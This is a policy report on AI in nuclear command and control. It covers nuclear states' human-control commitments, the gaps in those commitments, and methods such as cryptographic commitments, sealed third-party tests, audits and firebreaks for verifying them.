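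STRATCOM also tests the command system as a whole. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* lists regular exercises, including simulated launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. The results are secret, and the institute thinks STRATCOM's methods may overstate how reliably the system would work in a war. It adds that AI would require reliability measures that the framework lacks. Even if all 20 simulated launches in a decade succeeded, they would rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. They also wouldn't show whether officers would recognise a false alarm, because they test whether the system can carry out an order.

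### Reviews of the whole system

A fail-safe review is a broader, independent examination of how a country could use nuclear weapons by accident, by misjudgement or without authority. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Little public information exists about how much the second review covered machine learning.

In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a fail-safe review that accounts for AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, people remained central to decisions and engineers could test the technology adequately. The Initiative thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. It also wants governments to review the AI they use outside launch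 systems, in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, where a mistake could affect how leaders interpret a warning.

This would fill part of the gap left by the Air Force's rules, because reviewers could follow an AI assessment from an intelligence office to the president. They could also recommend removing a dangerous connection without first estimating how often it would fail. But each review covers only the system as it is at the time, and developers may update a model several times before the next review.

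The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a risk framework for examining particular AI systems, with stricter oversight where a failure could lead to escalation. The framework sets no maximum failure rate, so officials would still have to decide what result was good enough. The Federation wants DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office to join the Nuclear Weapons Council to bring technical knowledge into such decisions. The council endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons and approves trade-offs between them. Its current members are senior defence and energy officials, none of whom specifically represents AI expertise.

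The Federation's 2026 report adds that before an agency moves a supporting tool into a more dangerous role, it should test and review the tool again and obtain new authorisation. A program that sorts satellite images for analysts might make one mistake in 10,000 and still be very useful. If officers later used its output to decide whether to recommend a launch, the same error rate could be disastrous, even though nobody had changed the code.

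## What governments have promised, and whether outsiders could check

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons in some form, but none has signed a binding international agreement on it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. Most of their promises would still allow software to set the threshold behind the advice a leader receives.

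### What each state has promised

Most of the wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Main commitment | Where the state made it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | To keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference |
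| United Kingdom | To maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | To maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, 2022 |
| Russia | That human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (unofficial translation) | National report to the 2026 conference |
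| China | To maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Meeting between Presidents Xi and Biden, November 2024 |
| India | That decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI |
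| Israel | No public commitment | |
| North Korea | No public commitment | |

These are all political commitments, which a government can drop or reinterpret without breaking a treaty. Pakistan's is the weakest of the seven, because it supports a principle that other states have adopted and urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that phrase covers only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, not Pakistan. But Pakistan also endorsed a more strongly worded declaration at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

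The United States has also written the principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The section states a policy and does not ban any particular system. In 2023 members of Congress proposed a firmer bill, which would have stopped the government spending money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system, but Congress did not pass it.

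Russia's position leaves the most room for change. In December 2024 the commander of its missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because AI had not yet been fully studied. That objection is to immature technology, so it could disappear as the technology improves. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) listed Russia and India among the states without a clear official position in October 2025, so both countries' commitments are recent.

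### Summits, votes and a failed conference

In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on military AI produced the "Blueprint for Action", which is not legally binding and repeats the language of the American, British and French paper. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it, but China did not.

Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was narrower than the Seoul text, which also covered the actions that inform and carry out a decision. China may have objected to the broader wording, or preferred a bilateral statement to a multilateral one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that even the narrower statement took a year of diplomacy. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*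 (2024), the statement did not arise from fear that either country was about to hand over control, so the leaders gave up something neither seemed to be planning.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It passed by a large majority, with the United States and Russia voting against. Such resolutions are recommendations, so even the states that voted for it took on no legal obligation.

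Su and colleagues report that, in closed meetings, officials from some countries without nuclear weapons worried that promises of human control might make it seem legitimate for a human to order a nuclear strike. Because of such objections, the United States dropped a sentence on nuclear weapons from the updated version of its 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking other countries' support.

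NPT members had another opportunity at their review conference in New York, from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The conference ended without agreement on a final document, even after the chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. Even an agreed document would not have covered India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined the treaty.

Talks between the United States and China resumed that autumn. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of results from Xi's September visit to Washington. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The list covers subjects from tariffs to giant pandas but does not mention AI in nuclear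 command.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the day after the meeting. Bessent first said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker because it would allow AI to make many smaller decisions alone.

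AsiaOne's account of the agreement is based on what Bessent said in that interview and cites no written text that might show which version the leaders meant. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the promises leave out

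The table applies three of the commitments to actions a government might take. The answers rely on a plain reading of each commitment, which a government could interpret differently.

| What a government might do | Biden–Xi statement | American, British and French paper | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let software decide to launch and carry out the launch | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Let software carry out the president's order without human crews | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
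| Let software decide how much evidence of an attack is enough, then advise the president | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Let software discard faint signals before an officer sees them | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |

Only the joint paper clearly covers advice, because it includes actions "critical to informing" a decision. But it doesn't define "critical" or "involvement". Warning satellites already use software to separate missile plumes from background heat, and few pieces of information would matter more to a president. If a person must be involved each time, the three governments may already be breaking their promise. But if it is enough that an engineer once wrote the rule, almost any software would comply, including software with a launch threshold that an engineer chose without telling anyone.

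A government could keep a promise to have a "human in the loop" and still let a machine set the launch threshold. The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition under which such a system must require a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A president who approves a strike after seeing only "attack confirmed" could satisfy that definition.

A lack of time can also make human control mostly a formality. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired a cruise missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. If software had produced an assessment in the first few seconds, an officer would have had little time to do anything but accept it.

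According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term for NC3 refers mainly to software used in technical command systems, while the American term covers everything from awareness of a threat to the management of forces. A joint promise to keep AI out of NC3 could therefore cover an intelligence tool in the United States but not in China.

In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) calls the Biden–Xi statement an important starting point, but thinks the greatest danger may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe. That danger is hard to address with a promise about who gives the order. To address it, a promise would have to name the person who approves each threshold and require that person's approval for any later change.

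### Why a rival's software is hard to check

If governments did adopt such a promise, they would need to know whether their rivals were keeping it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

Arms control has traditionally dealt with physical objects. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. A missile silo is hard to hide, but an operator can replace a program in minutes and keep both versions on the same computer.

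Six methods could provide some evidence:

| Method | What a rival would learn | What secret it might expose | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public declaration | The official policy | Very little | Ignore the policy or secretly replace it |
| Talks on doctrine and test standards | Which mistakes the other side tests for, and what result it accepts | Kinds of attack that the software handles badly | Test one version and use another |
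| Observed exercise | Whether people take part in each visible step | Timings, locations and communication links | Turn on an automatic mode after the observers leave |
| Inspection of procedures | Who must agree before an order goes out | Whom to attack, or how to fake an order | Change the software but keep the same checklist |
| Cryptographic commitment | Whether a particular file has changed | Nothing until someone opens the file | Run a different file, or alter the data that the program receives |
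| Sealed test by a third party | Whether the software passes agreed tests | The threshold, if the rival sees enough separate results | Install an update after the test |

A declaration is the easiest kind of promise to make and to break. American intelligence seems to have missed the Soviet Perimeter launch system for about five years, so a false declaration about such a system might go undetected for a long time. A detailed declaration still gives a government's own officials something to cite if a colleague proposes breaking it. "A named officer must approve every change to the launch threshold" would be much more useful for this than "humans will remain in control".

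Talks about testing would be a modest next step. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states could identify which features of AI they find destabilising and discuss how to reduce the risks. Perry World House points out that many relevant testing standards come from commercial AI and are already partly public, so a government could agree to use one without describing a secret program.

Russia may be a difficult partner in these talks. In 2024 it opposed using the terms "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Russia has a point about the definitions, but these qualities are among the main things an auditor would want to examine. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by specifying a test instead, such as requiring each state to feed a recorded false alarm into its software every year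 and report whether an officer caught it.

### What visitors could see

In an observed exercise, a government would invite foreign officers to watch its staff respond to a simulated attack. The visitors could see that a duty officer telephones a radar site before calling the president, which is valuable evidence about human involvement, but they would not learn where the number on the officer's screen came from. They would also learn how long each step takes, which an enemy could use to plan an attack that arrived before the process finished.

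A state could also behave differently in a war than in an exercise. The system Lowther and McGiffin proposed has a manual mode and an automatic mode. Observers who watched a flawless demonstration of manual mode might learn nothing about when a president would switch to automatic.

Inspectors who read the written procedures would learn more about this, including whether one person or two must approve the switch and whether staff may reject the software's assessment. But the procedures might require officers to act when the system shows "high confidence", and a software update could lower the probability that counts as high from 99 to 90 per cent without changing that wording. Inspectors who reread the procedures the next year would not see the change.

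### Locking a threshold without revealing it

A cryptographic hash function can detect such a change. It turns any file into a short string of characters, which acts as the file's fingerprint. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If the function is secure, nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file or construct a second file that matches it.

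A government could give its rival the fingerprint of its warning software, including the threshold. An inspector who later examined the software could recalculate the fingerprint and see whether it matched. Until then, the rival would hold proof of which version the government had chosen without knowing anything about its contents.

A rival could work out a short piece of information from its fingerprint. If officials fingerprinted only the number 0.990, the rival could calculate the fingerprints of all 1,001 values from 0.000 to 1.000 and find the match almost immediately. Officials can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the threshold before they calculate the fingerprint, and keeping the random number secret.

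A government could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince its rival that the threshold in its file was above 99 per cent without revealing the exact figure.

None of this proves that the warning system uses that file. Some computer chips can measure the program they are running and sign the result, which would help if the rival trusted the chip, but the government being checked would own the chip and control the building it was in. That government could also connect the missiles to a second computer the rival didn't know about.

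The file can also stay the same while its effect changes. Suppose the committed program signals an attack at a probability of 99 per cent (odds of 99 to 1). Engineers then alter a program that processes the data beforehand, so that it multiplies the odds by ten. Evidence that supports a probability of only about 91 per cent would now set off the signal, although the fingerprint would still match. The commitment would therefore have to cover every program between the sensor and the president, along with the assumed prior probability of an attack.

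The fingerprint also changes whenever engineers fix a fault. A rival could not tell from the new fingerprint whether they had corrected a clock or lowered the threshold. Banning updates would prevent this, but each state would then have to keep using warning software with known faults.

### Testing in a sealed room

A third party could test what the software does instead of just confirming that it has not changed. Specialists acceptable to both governments would run the program through simulated attacks and false alarms in a sealed room and report only whether it passed.

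Reporting test results in more detail would help a rival check the software, but it could also reveal the launch threshold. Suppose the software recommends a launch only if an attack includes at least a certain number of missiles, somewhere between 1 and 1,024. If the rival could choose each test after seeing the previous result, it could find the number in ten tests, because each result would halve the range. A single "pass" or "fail" for 10,000 tests would reveal far less, but the rival would not learn which tests the software had failed or how badly.

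The testers would also need realistic data about missiles and sensors, and that data is secret. Each government might suspect that the other had recruited one of the testers. Even a government that was confident in its software might refuse the test, because a failure would show its rival that the warning system was unreliable.

The sealed test and the fingerprint work better together. The testers could record the fingerprint of the version that passed, and inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the version in service. The inspectors would have to arrive unannounced, because a day's notice would give operators time to reload the approved version. Few governments would give a rival's inspectors immediate access to a nuclear command centre, especially during a crisis, when the check would matter most.

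### Inspectors from the same country

A domestic audit avoids most of these obstacles. A government can give its own inspectors security clearances and let them read the code, the prior, the loss values and the logs. They can return after every update and follow a signal through every program instead of relying on one fingerprint. The US Air Force already uses independent inspectors for software that can affect a launch command, so extending such checks to software that provides warnings and advice would require new rules more than new technology.

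The government could also publish a report on each audit without revealing the threshold. It could state how many systems the inspectors examined, whether an authorized person had approved each threshold, and how many faults remained unrepaired. Legislators with security clearances could receive the details.

An audit by a government's own inspectors would give a rival little reassurance, because the inspectors might help the government lie. Review by allies could be an intermediate step. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states that already cooperate on strategy could develop a common framework for assessing AI risks. Britain and the United States, for example, might let each other's specialists examine some systems. This would make it harder for either government to ignore an embarrassing finding, but Russia and China probably wouldn't see either country as a neutral judge of the other.

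A domestic audit mainly protects a country from its own mistakes, while a check by a rival is meant to detect deliberate cheating. Governments can start domestic audits without waiting for an agreement on checks by rivals.

### Firebreaks

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a plan to work with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab on a menu of specific policies that governments could use to build safeguards into their own systems. Specialists will first test the proposals for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. They will then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the same measures could work there.

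The project assumes that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but cannot prevent every accident that AI might cause. The Arms Control Association editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes firebreaks as automated barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. It calls for nuclear states to hold technical talks about them. For example, one barrier might stop an AI-written intelligence summary from reaching the missile-warning display until an analyst had checked the original source. Another might stop a program from changing its own alarm settings.

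*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026) makes the related argument that security agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Firebreaks are a promising way to do this because an auditor can test one by sending a forbidden message and checking whether the barrier stops it. The principle of "meaningful human control" is too broad to test this way.

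Firebreaks can also be useful without verification by a rival. A country that stops its own software from exaggerating a false alarm is safer even if its opponent does nothing. The main drawback is delay. If a firebreak holds back a correct warning for three minutes, the president has three fewer minutes to respond. Designers would have to judge how many false alarms it must stop to justify that delay.

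The Arms Control Association's editorial also recommends moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This could make verification much easier, because if crews needed a day to prepare a missile for launch, inspectors could check the missile instead of the code. A state could still reverse the arrangement, but the work would take time and satellites might see it. The usual objection is that in a crisis, rivals might race to make their missiles ready again, each treating the other's preparations as a sign of attack.

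### Is an imperfect check worth having?

Sceptics think governments should not accept limits they cannot verify. Improve the News Foundation, which summarises opposing views on news stories, reports their argument that agreements on military AI are "fundamentally unverifiable", which makes self-imposed limits "strategically foolish". A dishonest government would gain an advantage over an honest one that obeyed the agreement, perhaps without being caught.

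This argument is stronger for limits on useful abilities, such as faster targeting or better submarine tracking, than for a ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons. A state that secretly broke such a ban would risk its own machine starting a war by mistake. It would also gain no bargaining advantage, since an automated threat cannot frighten an opponent who doesn't know about it. But secret automation could still appeal to leaders who feared dying before they could respond, as Perimeter did to Soviet leaders.

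A check can be useful even if it can't prove that a rival is keeping its promise, and the sceptics are right that no method in the table could prove that. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. An honest rival would always pass a certain inspection, and a cheating one would pass half the time. If the rival passes, the chance that it is cheating falls to about 11 per cent. If it passes three independent inspections of the same quality, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

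This works only if the three inspections are independent. If one trick, such as reloading the approved software before visitors arrive, would defeat all of them, passing all three leaves the chance at about 11 per cent. Negotiators should therefore prefer a few checks with different weaknesses to many with the same weakness.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* reports that participants in US–China discussions agreed that cooperation on nuclear risks was still possible. It also notes that non-binding agreements can reduce risk and build trust. Some useful agreements require almost no trust. If a state announces a missile test in advance, its rival can watch the launch and check whether the notice was accurate. Such a notice helps only if it reaches the right people, and Norway's 1995 notice did not. The new US–China channel for AI incidents could serve a similar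 purpose if officials used it to report system malfunctions and the reports reached the officers watching early-warning screens.

Another common objection is that technology changes so quickly that an agreement might be out of date before anyone signed it. Perry World House thinks people overstate this problem, since militaries absorb new technology much more slowly than companies develop it. That is reasonable for large command systems, which take years to replace, but less reassuring for an AI model inside such a system, which a contractor might update several times a year.

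The more serious risk is that a weak agreement makes people stop worrying. Saltini and Pan, quoted by Su and colleagues, warn that promises of human control without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety". A legislature that believed the Biden–Xi statement had solved the problem might see no need to fund an audit. Governments could reduce that risk by stating what each promise leaves out, starting with the thresholds in their warning software.
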